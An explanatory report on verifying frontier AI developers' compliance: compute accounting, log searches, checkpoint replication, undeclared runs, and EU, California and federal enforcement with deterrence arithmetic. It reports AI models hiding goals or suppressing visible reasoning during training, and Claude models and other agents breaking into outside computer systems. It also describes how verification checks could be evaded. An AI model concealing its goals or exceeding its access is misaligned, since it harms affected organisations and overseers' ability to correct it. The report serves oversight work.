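Repeating a test is the simplest of these checks, provided the inspectors have the right model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running tests on secure hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved, and checking that the tested model is the one the developer trained or deployed.

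Repeating a test can show that the developer reported its score honestly, but not that a model with that score is safe. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. The wording of a rule therefore limits what any audit can detect. If the law only requires a model to be "adequately safe", inspectors may never be able to prove a violation, but if it requires a named test on a named checkpoint before release, they can check whether the developer ran it.

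### Counting compute

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it to decide which developers have extra duties. A 2025 American export framework, for instance, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

An inspector can estimate the number of operations in a training run from the model or from the hardware. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. For the hardware estimate, if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed during training, the same run takes 50 million chip-hours, or about 104 days on 20,000 chips.

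The two totals should agree, so a developer that understates the size of its model has to explain the extra chip-hours. But the 40% figure is uncertain. If inspectors can confirm the 50 million chip-hours but know only that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of full speed, the run could have used anywhere from 5.4 to 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of this percentage among the unsolved research problems.

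Compute totals can differ even more depending on what is counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that developers count everything they spend on developing a model, including abandoned versions, data preparation and any "teacher" model whose outputs they use for training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches and repeated computation.

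A hypothetical project shows how much the two approaches can differ. Compute is given in units of 10²⁵ operations, so the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations is 10.

| Activity | Compute | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Abandoned and repeated runs | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Training a teacher model | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Generating training data | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
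| Safety work that adds no capability | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Another company's free, open model | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17.5 | 7.2 | 14.0 |

The project is below the threshold on the narrow count and well above it on the broad one, although the developer reports every figure honestly. Under the narrow rule, there would be no violation for any audit to find.

In the best-known real example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. According to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful model from which V3 had learned.

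Casper and colleagues also exempt two kinds of compute from the broad count. The first is compute used to make other developers' open resources, because it is often impossible to trace. The second is compute used for work that only reduces risks to society, so that the threshold does not discourage such work. Developers could abuse both exemptions. A developer could release a half-finished model, download it again and leave out the compute already used to train it, so Casper and colleagues suggest still counting the compute behind anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. To claim the safety exemption, a developer would have to justify in writing why the work added no capability.

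They also recommend an itemised report that explains each estimate and exemption, because inspectors can test a claim that the abandoned runs used 1.8 units more easily than they can test a single total. They would set separate thresholds for compute and money. Machine-generated data takes a lot of compute and little money, while data from human workers takes little compute and a lot of money, so a developer that shifts between them to stay under one threshold moves closer to the other. Some ambiguity will remain, for example when several models use the results of the same basic research.

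### Documents, interviews and logs

Inspectors can read documents and question staff without any new technology. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, did both for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a later and much more extensive METR assessment inside Anthropic, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

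That is roughly half a year's work for one person. Even at a million dollars per person-year, it would cost about half a million dollars, far less than the 8 million assumed for an inspection in the earlier examples. But Anthropic was cooperating, and METR was studying the company's rate of progress rather than looking for a violation. If a developer were unwilling, inspectors could spend most of their time trying to get the documents.

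There are too many logs for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An inspector would face the same problem of finding a few bad events in a vast archive, although these incidents were not violations of rules about training runs.

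Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and found them only while gathering material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which a person would have needed almost 400 working years to read at five minutes each. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the company found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

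The first search therefore missed a quarter of the incidents now known. Reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have helped, because the fourth incident was not among them. It is also hard to say how reliable the second search was, since a method that catches each incident only half the time would still find all four once in 16 attempts. A company can reasonably use its own model to look for its own mistakes, but a regulator would want a tool that the developer had not built.

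### Repeating part of the run

A training log should describe how the model got from one checkpoint to the next. Inspectors who have the earlier checkpoint, the code and the data can repeat that stretch of training and check whether they get the later checkpoint. If they don't, something in the log is wrong.

Here, spending more clearly raises the chance of detection. Suppose the 50 million chip-hours cost $2 each, for a total of $100 million, and inspectors divide the run into 1,000 equal segments. Repeating one segment then costs $100,000. The table gives the chance that inspectors detect at least one false segment by repeating segments chosen at random, assuming that repeating a false segment always exposes it.

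| Segments repeated | Cost | If 10% are false | If 1% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.5 million | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | $1 million | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | $2 million | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | $5 million | 99% | 40% |

Each extra segment checked raises the chance of detection by less than the one before, as the oracle game requires. It also takes much less checking to catch extensive falsification than to catch a small change to the record.

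Inspectors would first need a computing facility that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between rival countries, though a national regulator and a company might manage it more easily. Computers also don't always reproduce a training step exactly, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a developer could try to hide a falsehood within that tolerance. According to Baker and colleagues, how to recognise code and data designed to fool such checks is an open research problem.

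Even a perfect match proves only that the recorded data and code produced this part of the model. It cannot show that the developer ran a safety test that left no trace in the model, or that it had no other training run under way in another building.

### Looking for undeclared runs

Inspectors looking for an undeclared run can start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they had access to the data centres. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed.

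Inspectors can use the number of chips in a building to estimate how much computation a developer could have done there. In six months, 20,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours. If the declared run took 50 million, 37.6 million are left. At 40% of full speed, those would provide 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about half of what a second run would need to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. To reach it, the chips would have to work at 74% of full speed during those hours. The inspectors can therefore make a strong case that nobody hid such a run in this building, even if they don't know how the developer used the remaining hours.

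The argument fails if a developer spreads one run over several sites that have spare computing time. Scher and Thiergart warn that several facilities with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. They favour tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

Other methods observe the computing itself. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. Some security features are already common, and some of the external devices could be added to existing chips. But Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, determined violators could get around all three. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use power use alone to tell one kind of work from another when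 the operator is trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful about placing a secure processor beside each chip to compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years.

A regulator could also make large undeclared training runs harder to carry out. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the flow of data into and out of groups of, say, 128 chips. A developer could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but could not efficiently combine them with thousands of others to train a model.

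Both reports are written for the case of a government determined to cheat on a treaty. A company has fewer resources and operates under the regulator's laws, so the same equipment may be good enough for domestic use before it is good enough for treaties. It is hard to say how good the equipment is. The summary table in Baker and colleagues' report rates each method's strengths and weaknesses but gives no prices or error rates.

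Their remaining methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. These could begin with relatively little preparation, and whistleblowers and interviews can reveal violations that leave no technical trace. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. Baker and colleagues are unsure, because effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

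Suppose that 20 employees know about a violation and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 33%, which is above the 25% deterrence threshold even without an inspection. If only five employees know, the chance is 10%. Assuming independence probably makes these figures too high, because colleagues have the same managers and often own stock in the company, so whatever keeps one of them quiet may keep them all quiet. Better protection for whistleblowers would raise the 2%, unlike a larger inspection budget.

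### Following a model through training

Regulators and outside testers usually see a model when it is nearly finished. Some safety researchers want third parties to carry out training-run assessments, which follow a model through post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes its behaviour with examples and rewards. They worry that a model might learn to pursue its own goals and hide them, so that tests of the finished model might find nothing, though nobody knows how likely this is. Assessors who examined earlier checkpoints might find one that still reasoned openly about deceiving its trainers.

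An assessment could have up to three parts, each of which asks more of the developer in a different way:

- **Testing checkpoints.** Evaluators test versions of the model from different points in the run. The developer can run the tests for them, but evaluators learn more if they can question the checkpoints directly and follow up on odd answers.
- **Inspecting the training material.** Evaluators study the examples, the tasks and the scoring systems that reward the model, to find out whether training rewarded the bad behaviour and where it came from.
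- **Reviewing decisions.** The developer keeps a record of what went wrong during the run and how it responded. If it repeatedly trained away alarming reasoning, the model may have learned only to stop writing such reasoning down.

Checkpoints could also help a regulator establish whether a developer took a required safety step. If the law requires training that makes a model refuse certain requests, checkpoints from before and after that training should respond differently to those requests. A decision log is weaker evidence because the developer writes it. There is also no standard yet for how much correction of this kind is too much, so inspectors might learn exactly what a developer did and still be unable to call it a violation.

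The main obstacle to inspecting a training run is the developer's need to protect its secrets. The developer can protect large datasets by keeping them on its own machines and limiting how much leaves. A new training technique is harder to protect, because it may fit in two sentences that an evaluator will remember. Pilot assessments could therefore use old runs, or only the data from between two checkpoints whose behaviour differs sharply. Cost is a smaller obstacle, because most of the work can take place while training continues and so need not delay the model's release.

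### What private evidence changed

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a private version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend.

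Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

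The private examples did not change the verdict, but they weakened part of the case for it. This would matter to a regulator because a model's limited abilities stop being reassuring as models improve. The extra evidence also took little work to examine. METR's reviewers worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

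The same report also estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public version did not reveal how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

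Even with more access, METR did not get a precise answer. After the eleven weeks at Anthropic, it estimated that scores on the company's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law had set its threshold at a doubling of the earlier rate, inspectors could have spent their whole budget and seen nearly everything without learning whether the developer had crossed it, which in the oracle game amounts to paying and getting no answer.

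METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Cotra would like evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Publishing evidence would also help a regulator, because developers will fear its audits more if they can see that its inspectors are competent.

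Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access for the pilot of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic opened its internal systems to METR researchers in October, much as it does to employees. All of these companies volunteered, so the results provide little evidence of how often an inspector would catch a developer that was hiding something.

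### What more money would buy

These checks suggest that the detection curve has a ceiling. Extra spending buys more interviews, larger samples and better searches of the logs, but only within the records and buildings that inspectors can reach. A simple formula for this is

I(x) = A(1 − exp(−x/b)),

where A is the highest chance of detection that the inspectors' access allows, and b measures how expensive their work is. Nobody has estimated either number. The table uses b = 2 and the payoffs from the earlier sections, with money in millions of dollars. It assumes that the regulator can't commit to an audit policy, that it can act only after finding a violation, and that developers don't conceal anything.

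| Ceiling set by access (A) | Spending needed for 25% detection | Violation rate | Violation rate if the work costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Impossible | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 3.6 | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 2.0 | 17% | 8% |
| 80% | 0.7 | 5% | 2% |

If the chance of detection is capped at 20%, no budget is large enough to reach the deterrence threshold, and making inspectors more efficient does not help. If the cap is just above the threshold, the regulator can deter violations only with difficulty, because the last few percentage points of detection are so expensive. In that case, the violation rate falls further when access doubles from 40% to 80% than when the cost of the inspectors' work is halved.

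The ceiling on the chance of detection probably differs from rule to rule. It should be fairly high for the compute used in a declared run, which inspectors can check in two ways, and low for whether a team conducted a safety review conscientiously. A regulator with a respectable average detection rate could still detect almost no violations of one rule, and a developer looking for a rule to break would choose that one.

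The curve may also be uneven at its low end, because a regulator has to build a secure computing facility before it can repeat any part of a run. Like the security clearances in the earlier example, this start-up cost favours a few thorough inspections, although the regulator can use the same facility for every developer.

Some checks also make concealment harder. A false story is more difficult to keep consistent when inspectors can examine suppliers' records and interview staff. If inspectors can repeat parts of the run, the developer also needs a false log that reproduces the real checkpoints, which takes far more work than editing a document. Reading more of the developer's own reports probably adds little, since a false report takes hardly more effort to write than a true one.

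The developer could, at little cost, send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint and log file during the run. A fingerprint is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, so it protects trade secrets. A fingerprint does not prove that a record is true. But a developer that wanted to deceive the regulator would have to prepare the false record during the run, before it knew whether an inspection was coming, and could not alter it undetected once inspectors started asking questions. Before training began, the regulator would need the legal power to demand these fingerprints.

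## Inspection powers and penalties for frontier developers

As of late 2026, the European Union can order a developer to open its models to outside experts and can fine it a share of its worldwide turnover. California can read what a developer publishes or submits, and can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The US government has a voluntary accord under which companies hire their own auditors, and senators have proposed a bill with daily fines. The regimes therefore differ in the loss f that a violator risks and in whether a bigger budget would raise the chance of detection.

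### Compute thresholds

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Category | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ |
| EU, model presumed to pose systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ |
| California, frontier model | More than 10²⁶ |
| New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ |

EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025) summarises the guidelines that set the first figure, which applies only to models that can generate language. The second figure is in Article 51 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, adds a revenue test. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

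The example model in the previous section took 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It would count as a systemic-risk model in Europe but fall below the thresholds in California and New York. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so another 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations of such training would bring the model up to the state's threshold. But SB 53 doesn't mention abandoned runs, teacher models or machine-generated data, which accounted for the difference between the project's two possible totals in the earlier example.

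California may revise its definitions. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review them every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model meets them.

### What the EU can demand

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Every provider must document certain information about its model and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also address dangers such as loss of control and cyberattacks.

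*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on one another. The AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and finally order the developer to fix a problem or take the model off the market.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office must consult a board of member states before it begins an evaluation. It can begin one only if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Article 92 sets no audit rate, so developers have to guess how likely an evaluation is.

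*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedures, lists what examiners can access during an evaluation: source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the examiners did, which should make it harder for the developer to learn which tests they ran and prepare for them next time.

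The list mostly concerns the model as it now exists and doesn't mention training logs, old checkpoints or interviews with engineers. It is open-ended, and employee-level access might well include the logs and checkpoints, but a developer could argue that evaluating a model doesn't extend to the history of its training. The Commission may have to learn that history from documents the developer wrote. It also can't arrive unannounced under Article 92, because a request for access has to state its purpose and set a deadline.

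The Commission chooses the outside experts, and neither text lets it charge the developer for them. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. These rules avoid the main conflict of interest in Gujarat's old audit system. The EU regime also comes closest to the oracle game, because the Commission can pay for more experts and longer tests and expect to find out more.

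Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine for intentional or negligent violations is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a developer that gives false, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusing access or ignoring a request for documents, but the Article contains no such ceiling. With a 1% ceiling for refusal, a developer facing a 3% fine for a violation could save money by keeping inspectors out.

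Money and staff may limit the Commission more than the law does. Christoph calls the unit that oversees systemic-risk models small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work, so 20 equally skilled people could in principle do about 40 a year, far more than the number of frontier developers. Finding 20 such people may be the harder part, since Christoph thinks the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller than the AI Office's staff.

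### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

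Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in an interview for *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. She said the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

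If the Commission chose companies because they had stayed silent, it would miss a developer that had filed a complete but false summary. Letters are cheap to send, but they raise the chance of detection only if the Commission can check the replies. For example, it could ask outside evaluators how much access they had. A developer that expected this would have good reason not to exaggerate the access it gave.

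Euractiv reports that if a developer ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, after which the developer risks a fine.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. If it does not, the Act does not forbid what happened, and f is zero whatever inspectors find. Andrš argues that the Act may extend to models a company never releases, which would matter a great deal here.

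Christoph suggests the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a guide to what comes next. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph believes platforms nevertheless took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions. This is plausible, but Christoph offers no measurements to support it.

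### California's documents

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

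SB 53 does not let officials enter a developer's premises, test a model or order an audit. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, but no agency has a right under SB 53 to see that version on request. The Attorney General could seek it as evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue. A larger budget would therefore let the state read the published documents more carefully and investigate more tips, but would not give it the power to inspect developers.

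An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later Assembly analysis.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), presents SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The verification part is much less developed, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

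Incident reporting also has gaps. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other categories cover more cases, such as a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but a developer might still not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody.

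Employees are California's most promising source of information about hidden violations. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report violations to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though older whistleblower law still protects others. An engineer who knows that a colleague skipped a test may be unsure which law applies.

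### The allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The dispute concerns a framework that OpenAI published in May, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). In the framework, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to place it in one of three tiers for each.

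OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. It assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber capabilities "critical". According to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. A court might have to decide whether the newer framework required the company to publish tiers or only to carry out the assessments. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty.

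The Midas Project made its case from public documents, without an inspection. When a law requires developers to publish information, anyone can notice that it is missing, so the chance of detecting that kind of omission is close to 100%. The chance is much lower when a developer publishes a tier for every risk without running the tests those tiers are supposed to be based on.

Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, pointed out that companies choose their own rules under SB 53 and then have to follow them. This limits what the law can deter. If a promised safety step turns out to cost $100 million, the developer can usually remove it from its framework instead of secretly skipping it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

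### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in late 2025. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, writing for a privacy professionals' association, describe California and New York as the first states to impose transparency and accountability requirements on frontier developers. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on the other two, according to KPMG (2026). In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus among such laws that developers must publish and implement safety frameworks.

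That approach suits a regulator with few inspectors, because rivals and watchdogs can help review the documents. Its weakness, as in California, is that developers write both the framework and the release report themselves. KPMG suggests that the state laws could together become a national standard in practice, but warns that the federal government may challenge or override them. SB 53 expressly states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A developer deciding whether to violate a state rule might reasonably doubt that the rule will still be in force when a case reaches court.

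The federal government has relied on promises. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

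The accord could still produce useful information, but a government agency can't raise the chance of detection under it by spending more, because the companies hire the auditors. This gives the auditors the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat. Breaking a voluntary commitment also carries no fine of its own.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in the Senate on 24 September 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote. A competing draft in the House of Representatives would block state laws on AI development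 for three years.

### How much detection the fines require

The table puts each maximum fine into the deterrence threshold, g/(g + f), with the gain g set at $100 million for illustration.

Here f must be the net loss from getting caught. If the developer must also give up the $100 million it gained, for example by redoing a skipped safety step, then f is the fine. If it keeps the gain, no detection rate can deter the violation unless the fine exceeds the gain. The last column shows the second case.

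| Maximum fine | $ million | Detection needed if the developer loses its gain | Detection needed if it keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | 1 | 99% | Impossible |
| California, three violations | 3 | 97% | Impossible |
| California, earlier proposal | 10 | 91% | Impossible |
| Senate bill, 30 days | 7.5 | 93% | Impossible |
| Senate bill, one year | 91.25 | 52% | Impossible |
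| EU, turnover of 1 billion | 30 | 77% | Impossible |
| EU, turnover of 20 billion | 600 | 14% | 17% |

SB 53 does not require violators to give up what they gained. The last column may therefore be more realistic for California, where a developer certain to be caught could still make a net gain of $99 million. The EU can order a developer to comply or withdraw its model, which would often remove the gain.

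California thus combines the smallest fine in the table with very little power to look for violations. A $1 million fine can deter only violations that save the developer little money. If a developer would save $100,000 by not preparing a required report, but would have to prepare it anyway once caught, a 9% chance of detection is enough to deter it, and a missing report is easy to notice. The fine therefore makes sense as a penalty for neglecting paperwork, but it is a very weak deterrent to skipping an expensive safety step, which is also the violation outsiders are least likely to see.

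The maximum penalty depends on how officials count violations, because SB 53 doesn't define a single violation. If each of the four risk tiers missing from each of OpenAI's three releases were a separate violation, the maximum would be $12 million rather than $3 million. Deterring a developer that stood to gain $100 million would still require an 89% chance of detection.

The Senate bill's fines are daily, so its figures depend on how long a violation lasts. A three-year violation could cost $274 million, which lowers the threshold to 27%. Daily fines also reward a developer for confessing early, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend. But confessing after ten days would cost only $2.5 million, so a developer that could keep its gain might break the rule on purpose and then confess. A skipped safety test might also count as a violation for only one day, in which case the fine would not grow.

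The European figure of 14% is a best case, because it assumes the maximum fine. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. If the fine is a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, the threshold is 63%. A fine also deters less if it comes late. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose one, and its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. If the developer paid the full $600 million after four years and discounted the future by 10% a year, the fine would be worth $410 million today and the threshold would rise to 20%.

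The Commission also plans to watch some developers less closely than others. Christoph notes that companies that have signed its voluntary Code of Practice can expect more trust, while those that haven't, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments in such codes when it sets a fine.

This rewards signing, but it could backfire if signing is easy. Suppose a signatory faces a 10% chance of detection and a non-signatory 20%, with f at 600. A violation is then worth 90 − 60 = $30 million to the signatory and 80 − 120 = −$40 million to the non-signatory, so a developer that planned to break the rules would sign. The Commission can avoid this by asking signatories for less paperwork while evaluating their models as often as those of non-signatories.

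### Losses beyond the fine

In practice, a violator may lose far more than the fine. To reach the 25% threshold in the running example, f has to be $300 million, so in California a developer that gives up its gain would also have to lose $299 million from causes other than the fine.

The largest such loss is probably access to the European market. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Suppose a model brings in $5 billion a year in Europe after running costs. Six weeks off the market would cost the developer about $577 million, nearly as much as the maximum fine on a turnover of 20 billion. Adding this loss to the fine would lower the threshold from 14% to 8%.

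Developers may doubt that a recall would happen, because it would also hurt the European businesses that use the model. If they put the chance at one in ten, the expected loss is only $58 million and the threshold falls to 13%. This is another example of the commitment problem, where a severe penalty deters little if developers don't expect the regulator to impose it.

In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it has proved a violation, based on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one. Like the regulator's power to act on suspicion in the earlier examples, this power risks delaying an honest company.

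A violation damages a company's reputation only if people hear about it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. This confidentiality is reasonable because developers may report more candidly in private, but it keeps customers from learning which company to punish. A lawsuit by the Attorney General would be public, and so would a watchdog's accusation, even if it turned out to be wrong.

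People injured by a model can also sue, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place, and they might claim damages far above $1 million. Such claims mostly follow actual harm. If a skipped test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a $10 billion judgment, it adds $10 million to the developer's expected loss, a tenth of what the violation earned. The developer would face this risk even without inspections, so it discourages the violation but doesn't increase what the developer could lose from an audit.
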